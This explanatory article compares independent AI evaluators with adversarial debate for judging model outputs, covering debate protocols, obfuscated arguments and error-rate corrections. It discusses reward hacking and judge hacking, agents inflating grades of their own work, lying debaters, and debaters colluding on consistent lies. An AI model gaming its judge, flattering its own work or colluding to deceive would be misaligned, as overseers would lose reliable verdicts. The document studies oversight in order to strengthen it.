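# Independent evaluators and adversarial debate as ways to judge AI outputs

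## Two ways to judge an AI system's work

AI systems write programs, proofs and reports faster than people can check them, so developers often use another AI model to judge which outputs are good. The two main methods are independent evaluation and debate. An independent evaluator is a model, program or person that scores an output it did not produce and gains nothing from the score. In debate, AI agents argue against each other so that the argument exposes errors. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way for people to supervise systems whose work they could not judge unaided.

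Both arrangements end in a verdict, and either verdict can be wrong. The differences are easiest to see on a single piece of work.

### A faulty program

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) gave language models problems from programming contests. One problem is about trees made of n numbered points. Point 1 is the root, and every other point has a parent. A point's subtree is that point and everything below it. Given n and a target s, the program must print a tree whose subtree sizes add up to s, with as few children per parent as possible, or "No" if no such tree exists.

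The smallest sum comes from hanging every other point directly from the root. The root's subtree then has size n and the other n − 1 subtrees have size 1 each, so the sum is n + (n − 1) = 2n − 1. The model's program instead treats a target as too small only when s is below n. On the input "3 3" (three points, target sum 3), it prints "Yes" and a tree whose subtree sizes add up to 3 + 1 + 1 = 5. None of the three sample inputs in the problem statement has a target from n to 2n − 2, so anyone who tries only the samples will miss this fault. The program passes four of ten hidden tests.

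Those hidden tests supply the ground truth, which is the correct verdict as established by a source other than the judge. A judge can make two kinds of error. A false acceptance is passing a wrong output, and a false rejection is failing a correct one. Many papers call a false acceptance a "false positive" because they count "this is correct" as the positive verdict. A judge can be good at avoiding one error and bad at avoiding the other. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites an experiment by Mahmud in which twelve current models reviewed matched pairs of correct and buggy circuit descriptions. Depending on the model, they rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones, while all but one missed at most 3.5% of the buggy ones.

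### An evaluator scores it

Where a test suite exists, the evaluator can be a program that runs the tests, which the tree program fails. Where none exists, a model can read the problem and the code and return a verdict without hearing arguments from anyone else. Elasky and colleagues also tried this, with a smaller model judging a larger one's work. The smaller model traced the three samples and one trivial case with two points, ticked off a list of checks and accepted the tree program.

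That was a false acceptance, the typical mistake for this judge. Across all the problems, 17.0% of its verdicts were false acceptances and 4.7% were false rejections. Other models tend toward false rejection instead. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) had five models judge short programs without running any tests, and found substantial false rejection even with the simplest instructions.

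An evaluator can test work by using it as well as by reading it. In March 2026 Anthropic described a set-up for building web applications in which the evaluator opened the running application in a browser and clicked through it as a user would. It then graded the work on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If the work scored below the minimum on any criterion, it went back to the model that had built it, with detailed comments. Anthropic separated building from evaluating because agents that graded their own work tended to praise it, even when a human could see that it was mediocre. The separate evaluator was also lenient at first, but it was easier to correct. The developer read its logs to find verdicts they disagreed with, then rewrote its instructions.

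In the basic scheme, information passes only from the model that did the work to the evaluator, which alone decides the verdict. The evaluator's reward does not depend on that verdict. To catch the fault in the tree program, the evaluator must come up with an input like "3 3" on its own.

### A critic attacks it before a judge

Judged debate adds someone with a reason to look for that input. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used a simple form of it at Google DeepMind. Their tasks were mathematics problems, but the procedure carries over directly to the tree program:

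1. The proposer reads the problem, reasons privately and writes a solution.
2. The critic reads the problem and the solution, but not the proposer's private reasoning, and writes a short critique (at most 150 words in the longest version).
3. The judge, a weaker model that stays unchanged throughout, reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and decides whether the solution is correct. It does this eight times independently.
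4. The proposer's reward r is the share of the eight votes in its favour. The critic's reward is 1 − r.

Suppose the critic writes that the program prints a tree with sum 5 when given the input "3 3". The judge then only has to follow that input through the code and add three numbers, instead of searching for a failing input. If seven of the eight votes go against the program, the proposer earns 0.125 and the critic 0.875.

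The critic would earn the same 0.875 by persuading the judge to cast seven votes against a correct program. The payoffs depend only on the judge's decision, so the procedure relies on false accusations being harder to sustain than true ones. In a longer version, the proposer can reply to the critique before the judge votes. Kenton and colleagues also tried two instructions for the critic. One was to confirm correct solutions and criticise only material flaws, and the other was to make the strongest case against the solution. The reward was 1 − r under both, so a critic that followed the first instruction would sometimes reduce its own reward.

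The original proposal, by Irving and colleagues, differs slightly. Two agents each state an answer, possibly the same one, and then take turns making short statements about the question. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the winner. On the tree problem, each agent would submit its own program and try to break the other's.

To find out whether the opponent contributes anything, researchers compare debate with consultancy, in which one agent argues for an answer and no one replies. Elasky and colleagues made such comparisons in steps, giving the judge more to read at each one. At the first step, the judge sees only the problem and the answer, so it is a plain evaluator. At the next, it also reads the proposer's defence of the answer (consultancy), and at the one after that, it reads a critic's argument as well. The judge is the same model at every step, so any change in its accuracy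 comes from what it has read.

### Several agents discuss it and vote

A third scheme is often called "multi-agent debate", but its agents have no opposed rewards and there is no judge, so *group discussion* is a better name. *Debate or Vote* (2025) describes the usual procedure. Each of N agents first answers independently. In every later round, all the agents simultaneously revise their answers after reading the previous round's answers from the agents they are connected to. The most common answer after the last round becomes the final answer. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) uses nearly the same procedure, in which each agent receives its own earlier response and a summary of the others' responses, including their reasoning.

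If three such agents are asked whether the tree program is correct, two might check only the samples and answer yes, while the third finds "3 3" and answers no. An immediate vote would accept the program by two to one. If the agents talk first, the two may trace the input, see the fault and change their answers, so that the group rejects the program unanimously. Alternatively, the third may notice that it is outnumbered and give way, so that the group accepts the program unanimously. The procedure treats both outcomes alike because it counts final answers and has no separate step for checking the reasons behind them. The immediate vote is therefore the natural comparison for this scheme, as consultancy is for judged debate. *Debate or Vote* uses it to isolate what communication adds.

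### What "symmetric" means

People describe debate as symmetric and evaluation as asymmetric, and the description runs together three properties that can come apart.

*Equal abilities* means that neither side is better at the task or at arguing about it. Irving and colleagues want this because a much stronger agent might tell lies that its opponent could not refute. They get it by having one model debate itself.

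Players have *equal roles* if they have the same moves, the same information, and the same conditions for winning. Two agents who each answer a question and then argue have nearly equal roles, but one of them speaks first, which may be an advantage or a handicap. Irving and colleagues suggest having both speak at once, or playing the game twice and reversing the order the second time.

*Opposed payoffs* means that whatever one player gains, the other loses. In a zero-sum game, the two payoffs always add up to zero, as when a judge gives one agent a score of a and the other −a. The rewards r and 1 − r add up to 1 instead, but this doesn't change how anyone should play. Subtracting ½ from each gives r − ½ and ½ − r, which add up to zero, and subtracting a fixed amount from a player's reward never changes that player's best move.

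So a proposer and a critic can play a zero-sum game even though their roles are quite different. Similarly, the kicker and the goalkeeper in a football penalty kick have different jobs, but one's success is the other's failure. From here on, "symmetric" on its own refers to roles.

| Scheme | Abilities | Roles | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents answer and argue (Irving and colleagues) | Equal: one model plays both sides | Equal, except for who speaks first | Opposed |
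| Proposer and critic (Kenton and colleagues) | Equal: one model plays both sides | Different | Opposed: r and 1 − r |
| Proposer and critic (Elasky and colleagues) | Equal: one model plays both sides | Different | Not opposed: both can win, both can lose |
| Group discussion | Equal or unequal | Equal | None |
| Independent evaluator | Equal or unequal | Different | The evaluator has none |

In the version in the third row, the critic may agree with the proposer, and it wins if the judge finds its stance correct. Both agents win if the program is right and the critic agrees, and both lose if the program is wrong and the critic misses the fault. This removes the critic's incentive to attack good work. Irving and colleagues considered a related idea, rewarding both agents when both are honest, but rejected it because they had no independent definition of honesty to reward, and two agents with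 a shared interest could settle on lies that sounded consistent. That danger is less pressing for Elasky and colleagues, who describe winning in the agents' instructions but do not train the agents on the outcome.

### Why anyone should believe the verdict

Judged debate also has a judge, so it is more useful to ask what justifies relying on the judge than to ask whether to use a judge or a debate.

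Users can decide whether to trust an evaluator by looking at its false acceptance and false rejection rates, measured on outputs with known ground truth. The case for trusting debate rests on the debaters' incentives. Irving and colleagues base their proposal on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", though they say that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical matter. If it does, a proposer who expects a capable opponent does best by giving an answer that will survive attack, and the judge can be right about questions it could never have settled alone.

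A developer can ask for both a track record and an argument from incentives. Kenton and colleagues checked their debate judge against an answer key, as one would check an evaluator. When there is no answer key, an evaluator's record has to come from other tasks that somebody could check, and it may not transfer. The argument from incentives can still be made without an answer key, but evidence for it is hard to get for the same reason.

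### Judging one output, and training on the verdicts

A team deciding whether to use the tree program needs a single verdict. If that verdict is a false acceptance, the team has a broken program, but the harm is limited to the team unless others rely on the program.

Developers can also use verdicts to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many outputs, each output receives a reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make highly rewarded outputs more likely. A reward is called verifiable when a program can compute it, for example by comparing an answer with a key or running a test suite. When no such program exists, developers can use another model's verdicts as the reward, a method called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

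A model trained on a judge's verdicts can learn to exploit any systematic mistake in them. If the judge traces only the sample inputs, it will reward programs that work on the samples, and training will not push the model to get the other inputs right. Reward hacking means raising the reward by exploiting errors in how it is assigned, without doing the task better. It is called judge hacking when the weakness is a judge's bias or blind spot, and a critic can do it as well as a proposer. Training also weakens the evidence that justified trusting an evaluator, because error rates measured on ordinary outputs may not hold for outputs from a model trained to score well with that evaluator.

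The two kinds of error also weigh differently here. As Elasky and colleagues point out, a false acceptance teaches the model that flawed work is good enough, whereas a false rejection only withholds a reward that good work deserved. (A judge that rejects most correct answers would still leave the model little to learn from.)

Irving and colleagues intended debate as a training method. After training, the system can give its answer without debating, so a user might never see an argument. Much of the later research instead tests debate at the time of use, without training the models further. Elasky and colleagues take this approach and warn that more accurate verdicts do not guarantee that training on them will produce a better model. Kenton and colleagues trained models on the judge's verdicts. They kept the ground truth out of the debate rewards and used it only to check, during training,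 whether the judge was still telling right answers from wrong ones.

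## The case for debate: an opponent can expose what a judge would miss

People can train an AI system on some tasks by demonstrating them. On harder tasks that they cannot demonstrate, they can still recognise a good result. Irving and colleagues were concerned with still harder tasks, where an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for a person to notice. A second system could point out the flaw, but the person might be unable to tell whether the criticism is sound. A third system could criticise that criticism, and so on. In a debate, two agents carry out this sequence, answering each other until they reach a claim simple enough for the person to judge.

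"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of two debaters advising a judge on where to go on holiday. One answers Alaska and the other Bali. The judge prefers Bali because it sounds warmer, until the first debater points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one debater doesn't expect anything more it could say to change the judge's mind.

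A full comparison would cover beaches, seasons and every other destination, but the debaters skip nearly all of it and follow a single line of argument. Irving and colleagues argue that one line is enough if both debaters choose their moves well. They compare debate to Go. A novice cannot evaluate a professional's opening move, but can count the score at the end of a game between two strong players, and the result is evidence about the opening.

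Two rules of debate put a liar at a disadvantage. A debater loses if it changes its answer halfway, say from Alaska to Hawaii, and it can win by refuting a single one of its opponent's claims, even if the others stand. A liar therefore has to defend every part of a false story, while its opponent has to refute only one. This is the intuition behind the premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If the premise holds, Irving and colleagues hope that both debaters will be honest at a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone.

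"AI Safety via Debate" reports a test on images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of each image. Given six random pixels, it identified 59.4% of the digits. In the debate, an honest debater and a lying one, who both saw the whole image, each named a digit and then took turns revealing pixels. The honest debater won on 88.9% of the images, but part of that gain came from the judge choosing between two digits instead of ten. A fairer comparison is a version in which the liar named no digit and won if the judge picked any wrong one. The honest debater won 74.4% of the time in that version. The debaters could not lie about a pixel, and they searched for good moves with full access to the judge, so the experiment shows what happens when play is close to ideal.

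### One wrong number in a million

Suppose a proposer reads the amounts on 1,048,576 receipts and reports their total, but misreads one. An evaluator who checks k randomly chosen receipts against the proposer's list of amounts finds the mistake with probability k/1,048,576. Checking a thousand receipts gives about a 0.1% chance of finding it, and a 50% chance requires checking 524,288.

Now add a critic that has also read the receipts and arrived at a different total. The debate goes as follows:

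1. Each debater states a total for the first half of the pile and a total for the second half. The judge checks that each debater's two figures add up to the total it claimed before.
2. Because the debaters disagree about the whole, they must disagree about at least one half. They move to a half on which they disagree and split it again.
3. Since 1,048,576 is 2²⁰, one receipt remains after 20 splits. The judge looks at it.

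With only eight numbers (3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2 and 6), three splits are enough. Here the proposer has misread the final 6 as a 7:

| Numbers in dispute | Proposer's total | Critic's total |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2, 6 | 32 | 31 |
| 5, 9, 2, 6 | 23 | 22 |
| 2, 6 | 9 | 8 |
| 6 | 7 | 6 |

The procedure catches false accusations in the same way. If the proposer's figures are all correct and the critic disputes the total anyway, the critic has to state a false figure at every split and finally misstate a receipt the judge can see.

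The human judge has done some additions and read one receipt, while the critic has read them all. A capable evaluator could also have read them all, but the judge would have had to take its report on trust. In the debate, the judge can confirm the misreading by looking at that one receipt. But the verdict shows only that the loser misstated it. The winner's total may still be wrong, because the winner may have misread a receipt in a part of the pile that the debaters never opened. The loser's total may even be right, if a second mistake in that part cancels the first.

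### From a pile of receipts to PSPACE

Debaters can also use halving when there is no list to search. In an example from Irving and colleagues, the proposer states how many prime numbers lie below a very large limit. The debaters repeatedly halve the disputed range until they disagree about a single number, and the judge tests whether that number is prime.

To find out how far the method reaches, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, meaning one whose number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. Complexity theorists sort yes-or-no questions by what it takes to decide them:

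- P contains the questions that a polynomial-time algorithm can decide alone.
- NP contains the questions for which every "yes" has a proof that a polynomial-time algorithm can check. Finding a school timetable without clashes may be hard, but checking one is easy.
- PSPACE contains the questions that a computer can decide with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. One example is which player wins from a given position in Go with a limit on the number of turns.

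PSPACE includes all of NP, because a computer can try every possible proof in turn and reuse the same memory each time. Theorists expect PSPACE to be much larger than NP.

A judge H must decide a yes-or-no question q. If a single prover gives H a proof x, the answer is "yes" when some x makes H(q, x) true, which is the definition of NP. If a critic may reply with y, the answer is "yes" when some x makes H(q, x, y) true for every y. Each further turn adds another "some" or "every". Irving and colleagues showed that when the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, optimal play lets a polynomial-time judge decide any question in PSPACE.

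Debate can let a judge check a computation that would take too long to run in full. A computer with m bits of memory can run for up to 2ᵐ steps before it repeats itself. Suppose the proposer claims that such a run ends in "yes". The proposer states the contents of the memory at the halfway point, and the critic picks the half it disputes. They repeat this on the disputed half, and after about m rounds a single step remains for the judge to check. Each statement is only m bits long, so the judge's work stays polynomial even though the run may be exponentially long. Debate can't settle problems outside PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, because a computer can work out who wins any such debate within that much memory by exploring the possible exchanges one branch at a time.

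A single prover is confined to NP only if it just hands over a proof. If a polynomial-time judge can ask it random questions, it can convince the judge of anything in PSPACE, by a 1992 theorem known as IP = PSPACE. But as Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) explain in *How to Avoid Debate*, that theorem requires a precise mathematical description of the computation, so it doesn't carry over when some steps are calls to a black box. Human judgement is a black box, because nobody can write down the program that produces people's opinions. The real theoretical advantage of a second debater is that halving still works in this case, since the judge never needs to look inside a step.

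Irving and colleagues rightly call these results analogies. The results depend on debaters with unlimited computing power, who can state the midpoint of an exponentially long computation.

### When neither debater can find the flaw

In the receipts example, the critic might know from a bank statement that the total is wrong but be unable to work out any of the subtotals. It would then have to guess at every split which half contains the mistake. Its chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is 1/1,048,576, the same as an evaluator's chance of finding the mistake by checking one random receipt.

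In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe a problem they call obfuscated arguments, which they encountered in debates between people on physics questions. It persisted after they had changed the rules to fix several other problems. They required a structured format of claims and objections because dishonest debaters were evasive. They added cross-examination because a debater could make an ambiguous statement and later choose whichever meaning suited it. In cross-examination, the opponent can question a saved copy of the debater that doesn't know how the debate continued.

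A dishonest debater builds such an argument by picking a sub-claim that would support its answer and has about an even chance of being true even if the answer is false. It argues for that sub-claim, then repeats the process many times. It ends up either defending something true or holding a collection of plausible false claims from which almost anything follows. Neither debater knows which claims are false.

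For example, a fast test can show that a large number is not prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater can still claim that the number is prime, divide the range of possible factors into intervals, and assert that each interval contains no factors. Both debaters know that at least one of these assertions is false, but the opponent would have to find a factor to say which one, and that is infeasible for large enough numbers.

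Barnes and Christiano think that a judge could learn to distrust this particular argument, because the honest proof looks so different. They found no such difference in the physics debates, where the honest arguments were also long and an error in any of many steps would have invalidated them. They mapped two honest arguments, and less than half of each contained around 30 claims. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident of a claim to favour the honest side. Accepting every argument in which the critic can't locate a flaw would let the obfuscated ones through, but rejecting every argument that the critic insists is flawed somewhere would rule out the honest ones too.

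Barnes and Christiano concluded that we can trust an argument only when a random search would probably find a flaw if the argument were wrong. The argument must therefore be short, or robust enough to fail only if many of its steps are wrong. In complexity terms, debaters limited to polynomial time can support only conclusions in MA, a class that resembles NP except that the checker may use randomness and has a small chance of error. MA is far below PSPACE, and they believe that many important decisions have no argument of the required kind.

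### Doubly-efficient debate: write everything out

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed a debate that an honest debater can win with a polynomial amount of computation, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. In the simplest form, the proposer writes out its whole argument step by step, the critic identifies one step as wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If the argument has T steps, each debater's work grows roughly in proportion to T log T, while the number of human judgements stays constant.

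Every step of the argument is written out, so a liar cannot hide a flaw in a part that nobody asks to see. The critic only has to go through the steps and predict what a human judge would decide about each one, which doesn't require solving a problem as hard as factoring.

Real judges disagree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give a version of debate for uncertain judgements. Their example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. The proposer leaves out one study and states that three quarters of people would see a clear flaw in its method. If the critic objects, the question goes to human raters, and the proposer wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to three quarters. The honest side wins at least three debates in five, and taking the majority verdict over enough repeated debates makes the result as reliable as needed.

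This version works only if small changes in the raters' opinions don't change the overall answer too much. If every judgement's probability shifts by at most δ, the probability of the final answer must shift by at most Kδ, for some constant K. The number of human judgements grows with K², so the saving disappears once K approaches the square root of T.

Debate requires someone to be able to write out the full argument in steps that a patient enough person could check, so it can't be used when the argument is too long to write down. For a large change to a software system, the proposer would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

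### Prover-estimator debate: make the proposer find the error

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) went back to splitting claims into parts but changed the critic's job. The proposer, called the prover, splits its claim into subclaims. The critic, called the estimator, gives a probability for each subclaim instead of having to say which one is false. The proposer then picks one subclaim and says whether the critic's probability for it is too high or too low, and the debate moves on to that subclaim. Human judgement decides the last round. At each stage, the proposer gains in proportion to the critic's error if it named the right direction, and loses if it named the wrong one.

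Suppose the proposer splits a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. The critic gives each a 90% chance of being true. The proposer will most likely pick a true one, for which 90% is only ten percentage points too low. If the proposer obfuscates again in the next round, the critic's error will be at most one percentage point. The proposer therefore earns almost nothing. If nobody can find the flaw, the proposer loses, whereas in the earlier protocol the critic did.

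Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two guarantees. The first protects against false answers. For any strategy a proposer uses, some critic can hold the proposer's average reward down to a level set by how often its answers are correct. The critic needs more computing power than the proposer, and the bound on how much more includes a factor of 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of subclaims in each split. For ten subclaims that factor is about a billion, so the guarantee is practical only when each split has very few subclaims.

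The second guarantee is that an honest proposer can win, provided it knows the correct answer to every subclaim and its way of splitting the claim is stable. A split is ρ-stable if, when each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of changing. Suppose a claim about a drug rests on a majority of studies, and two thirds of them support it. Overturning the majority would take errors in a sixth of all the studies, which is a quarter of the favourable ones, so ρ is 4. If a conclusion instead needs all of its 100 steps to hold, a single error overturns it, and ρ is 100.

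Without stability, a dishonest critic can defeat a true argument by slightly lowering many of its probabilities. The protocol therefore errs towards false rejection, because it rejects fragile arguments whether or not they are true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable when arguments are built from fuzzy human opinions. For mathematics, where every step matters, they suggest that debaters could supply proofs that a computer can check.

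The guarantee against false answers holds on average over many questions, so the verdict on any particular question may be wrong. It also assumes that the proposer commits to a strategy first and that the critic then finds the best reply to it. Experiments are needed to find out whether training leads language models to play this way. A revision in July 2026 corrected an error in the main theorem caused by the original definition of stability. The claim in the abstract is now to "mitigate" obfuscation, which is more modest than the claim in the title.

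### Fragile claims and robust ones

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, found a simpler protocol for the same kind of problem. The proposer splits its claim into subclaims and states which are true. If the critic shows that the split is too sensitive to error, the proposer loses at once. Otherwise the critic draws one subclaim at random, using probabilities calculated from the structure of the split, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

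If the proposer says that two thirds of the papers in a field support a claim, and the claim is false, it must have misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers. A paper drawn at random from those it listed as supporting the claim will be a misdescribed one with probability at least 1/4. If the proposer instead says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, one misdescribed paper could change the outcome, and the critic would have to check all 50. The protocol lets the critic reject that argument as too sensitive to a single error.

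The critic doesn't need to know which subclaims are false. If every split has sensitivity ρ and the debate has d levels, a debater defending a false claim loses with probability at least 1/ρᵈ, so about ρᵈ repetitions are enough to expose the claim. Unlike the guarantee for prover-estimator debate, this one covers each individual question, and honest play is the best strategy whatever the other side does.

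Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better while human judgement remains a black box. For a claim with this structure, the critic and judge together must make on the order of ρᵈ checks. In the receipts example, each of the 20 splits has a sensitivity of 2, so they must make about 2²⁰ checks, as many as there are receipts in the pile. The halving debate is consistent with this limit because the critic had already read every receipt, which spared the judge from doing so.

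Claims at the other extreme are so robust that they need no critic. If a wrong conclusion requires more than 1% of the steps behind it to be wrong, 300 random checks will miss every error only about 5% of the time. Chen and colleagues used this principle to build protocols for a single prover. They object that debate assumes two equally able models with the right incentives, one of them truthful, which may not be realistic.

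In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) reduced the computation needed for this kind of checking by using developers' ability to save and restore an AI model's state. The checker asks a question, rewinds the model and asks another, so the model can't adjust its later answers to fit its earlier ones. They tested this on computations built from the digit classifier that judged the 2018 debates. The checker called the classifier about 76 times, whereas running the largest computation directly would have taken about 67 million calls.

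That method fails when one misread receipt can overturn the claim. The theoretical case for an opponent is therefore strongest for such fragile claims, provided the opponent can find the error.

### How much the judge has to read

Human time is usually the scarcest resource in oversight. To measure it, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) defined debate query complexity in *Debate is efficient with your time*. This is the smallest number of bits, counting both the question and the debate, that a judge must read to be certain of the right verdict when the honest debater plays well.

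In a debate over a calculation done by a circuit of s simple logic gates, each of which combines two bits into one, the proposer writes down the output of every gate. The critic names one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the critic's choice, which takes log₂ s bits, then the proposer's values for that gate's output and its two inputs. The total is log₂ s + 3 bits, or 23 for a million gates and 43 for a trillion.

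The same trick shortens any debate. The proposer can write out the calculation that the judge would have made from a long transcript, and the critic can point to a faulty step, so the judge doesn't have to work through the whole transcript. Brown-Cohen and colleagues used this to prove that, for every question debate can decide, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the length of the input. No protocol can do much better, because the judge has to read at least log₂ n bits if the answer can depend on any of the n input bits. For an input of a million bits, that is about 20.

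These figures measure only how much the judge reads. The theorem again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so it does not solve the problem of obfuscated arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list debaters with limited computing power as an open problem. A bit is also much simpler to check than a disputed sentence about law or physics.

### What the theory needs

1. The debaters must be about equally strong and play close to optimally. Irving and colleagues worried that training could go round in circles: both agents become honest, they forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, and then one of them starts lying again. Most of the theory assumes in addition that the debaters already know how the judge decides. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, studied debaters that have to learn this from the verdicts. They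 constructed cases in which opposed debaters never learn the right answers, although cooperating ones would do so after a fixed number of mistakes.

2. The judge must be reliable on small claims. People tend to accept arguments for what they already believe, and Irving and colleagues left open whether human judges are good enough. Formal work on debate mostly sidesteps the question by treating human judgements as the definition of what is correct, as Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, point out. They model a person who sometimes gets a check wrong while questioning a single AI system. Each extra check then gives a true claim another chance to fail. If the claim has to pass 20 checks and the person performs each one correctly 99% of the time, it may survive all of them only 82% of the time. Errors can also multiply in training. Lechner and colleagues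 showed that for some problems, k wrong verdicts force the debaters into many times k wrong answers.

3. The question must break down into parts that a person can judge, and the debaters must be able to find the breakdown. Sums split perfectly, because addition combines the parts. Irving and colleagues were unsure whether the same approach works when a conclusion depends on weighing many different kinds of evidence. Barnes and Christiano observe that experts are often justified in being 90% confident of something without being able to write down an argument that a layperson could check step by step. Their confidence may come from long experience with similar cases. A model that has learned from data may know things in the same way, and an honest debater would then have the right answer but no argument that the judge could follow.

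## The case for a separate evaluator: its error rates can be measured

Doctors can rely on a blood test without understanding its chemistry, because it has given the right result for enough patients whose condition they knew from another source. People can likewise rely on an evaluator that has judged enough outputs correctly when the right answer was known from another source. This doesn't require an argument that a weaker judge could follow, so an evaluator may be useful even where debaters can't break the question into steps.

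Measured error rates are most useful if the evaluator stays the same afterwards. A developer can keep the model, its version and its instructions constant and test it repeatedly on the same outputs with known ground truth. If it makes too many mistakes of one kind, the developer can change the instructions and measure again. Developers can also count a debate judge's mistakes, as Kenton and colleagues did, but they are then measuring the judge together with a particular proposer and critic. A more persuasive proposer or a weaker critic could change the error rates even if the judge stayed the same.

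### From the pass rate to the true success rate

Suppose an evaluator passes 62% of a model's outputs. Some of those are wrong, and some of the outputs it fails are right, so the model's true success rate could be higher or lower. To estimate it, a developer needs two figures from the labelled set. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of right outputs that the evaluator passes, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong outputs that it passes. (The 17.0% of false acceptances that Elasky and colleagues found is a share of all verdicts, so it is not an FPR.)

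If a share p of the outputs is right, the observed pass rate q is

q = p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR.

Solving for p gives

p = (q − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

Suppose an evaluator passes 90% of correct outputs (its true positive rate, TPR) and 20% of incorrect ones (its false positive rate, FPR). If it passes 62% of all outputs, the estimated share that are correct, p, is (0.62 − 0.20)/(0.90 − 0.20) = 0.60. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for imperfect medical tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for AI evaluators.

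The uncorrected 62% was close to the truth only because the model happened to be right about 60% of the time. The same evaluator would pass 41% of the outputs of a model that is right 30% of the time, and 83% of the outputs of one that is right 90% of the time. Lee and colleagues show that an imperfect evaluator makes weak models look better than they are and strong ones look worse, which here shrinks the 60-point gap between the two models to 42 points.

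The correction adjusts the average but doesn't correct individual verdicts. In the 60% example, the evaluator wrongly passes 8% of all outputs and wrongly fails 6%, so the errors nearly cancel in the pass rate even though 14% of the verdicts are wrong. How reliable a pass is also depends on how many outputs are right to begin with. When 60% are right, 87% of those that pass are right, but when only 10% are right, that share falls to a third.

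The same arithmetic applies to evaluators that look for rare failures, because most of their flags may be false. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Russell, 2026) describes 21 evaluators that monitor MagicSchool's AI tools for schools. At first, only 0.6% of their flags pointed to a real failure. The developers then required several runs of the same evaluator to agree before raising a flag, chose the best model for each evaluator and softened the criteria. To test these changes, they used one synthetic dataset to measure how often the evaluators raised a flag and another to check whether they caught egregious failures. The share of justified flags rose to 49%, and the evaluators still caught every egregious failure. However, the second dataset contained only the worst cases, so the softer criteria may let milder failures through.

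### How many labels the correction needs

Suppose people label 100 right and 100 wrong outputs, and the evaluator's measured rates are again 0.9 and 0.2. Lee and colleagues' formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.53 to 0.67 for the model's success rate, however many unlabelled outputs the evaluator scores. Labelling 200 random outputs from the model and ignoring the evaluator would give an interval about as wide, so an evaluator this inaccurate saves no labelling when it is used on one model.

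An evaluator that errs 3% of the time in each direction would narrow the interval to about three points either way. Reaching that precision by hand would take about a thousand labels. Measuring the error rates once and reusing them for every later model also saves labels.

The correction can give impossible results when the labelled set is very small. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied it to an evaluator that checked whether recommended items existed in a catalogue. One film catalogue had only three labelled examples of nonexistent items, and three of its four corrected rates were below zero.

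### When the error rates don't carry over

The rates apply to new outputs only if the evaluator is as good at judging them as it was at judging the labelled ones. The correction still works if the new outputs contain more mistakes, but not if the mistakes are harder to spot.

Suppose a second model is right 55% of the time, but its mistakes are more plausible, so the evaluator passes 40% of its wrong outputs instead of 20%. Its pass rate is 0.55 × 0.9 + 0.45 × 0.4 = 0.675. Correcting this with the old error rates gives an estimated success rate of (0.675 − 0.2)/0.7, or about 68%. The second model is five points worse than the first, but the uncorrected pass rates put it 5.5 points ahead, and the correction increases its lead to nearly eight points.

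Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a reversal of this kind in real data. Two evaluators judged answers by two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to questions from an exam benchmark. Fiedler measured each evaluator's quality as TPR − FPR, which is 1 for a perfect evaluator and 0 for one that passes right and wrong answers equally often. One evaluator scored 0.64 on Gemma's answers and 0.67 on Qwen's in mathematics, but 0.18 and 0.53 in biology. When Fiedler applied the evaluator's error rates on one model's biology answers to the other model, the correction ranked the two models in the wrong order with high confidence.

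Fiedler's remedy is to label some outputs from each model and check whether the evaluator's error rates differ before using the same rates for every model. The extra labeling gives up part of the saving. Error rates can also vary with output length. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), four evaluators generally became less accurate as outputs grew longer on three of six datasets, but on another some became more accurate. Training a model on an evaluator's verdicts can also change the evaluator's error rates.

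### What evaluators are made from

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* divides evaluators into programs, models and people.

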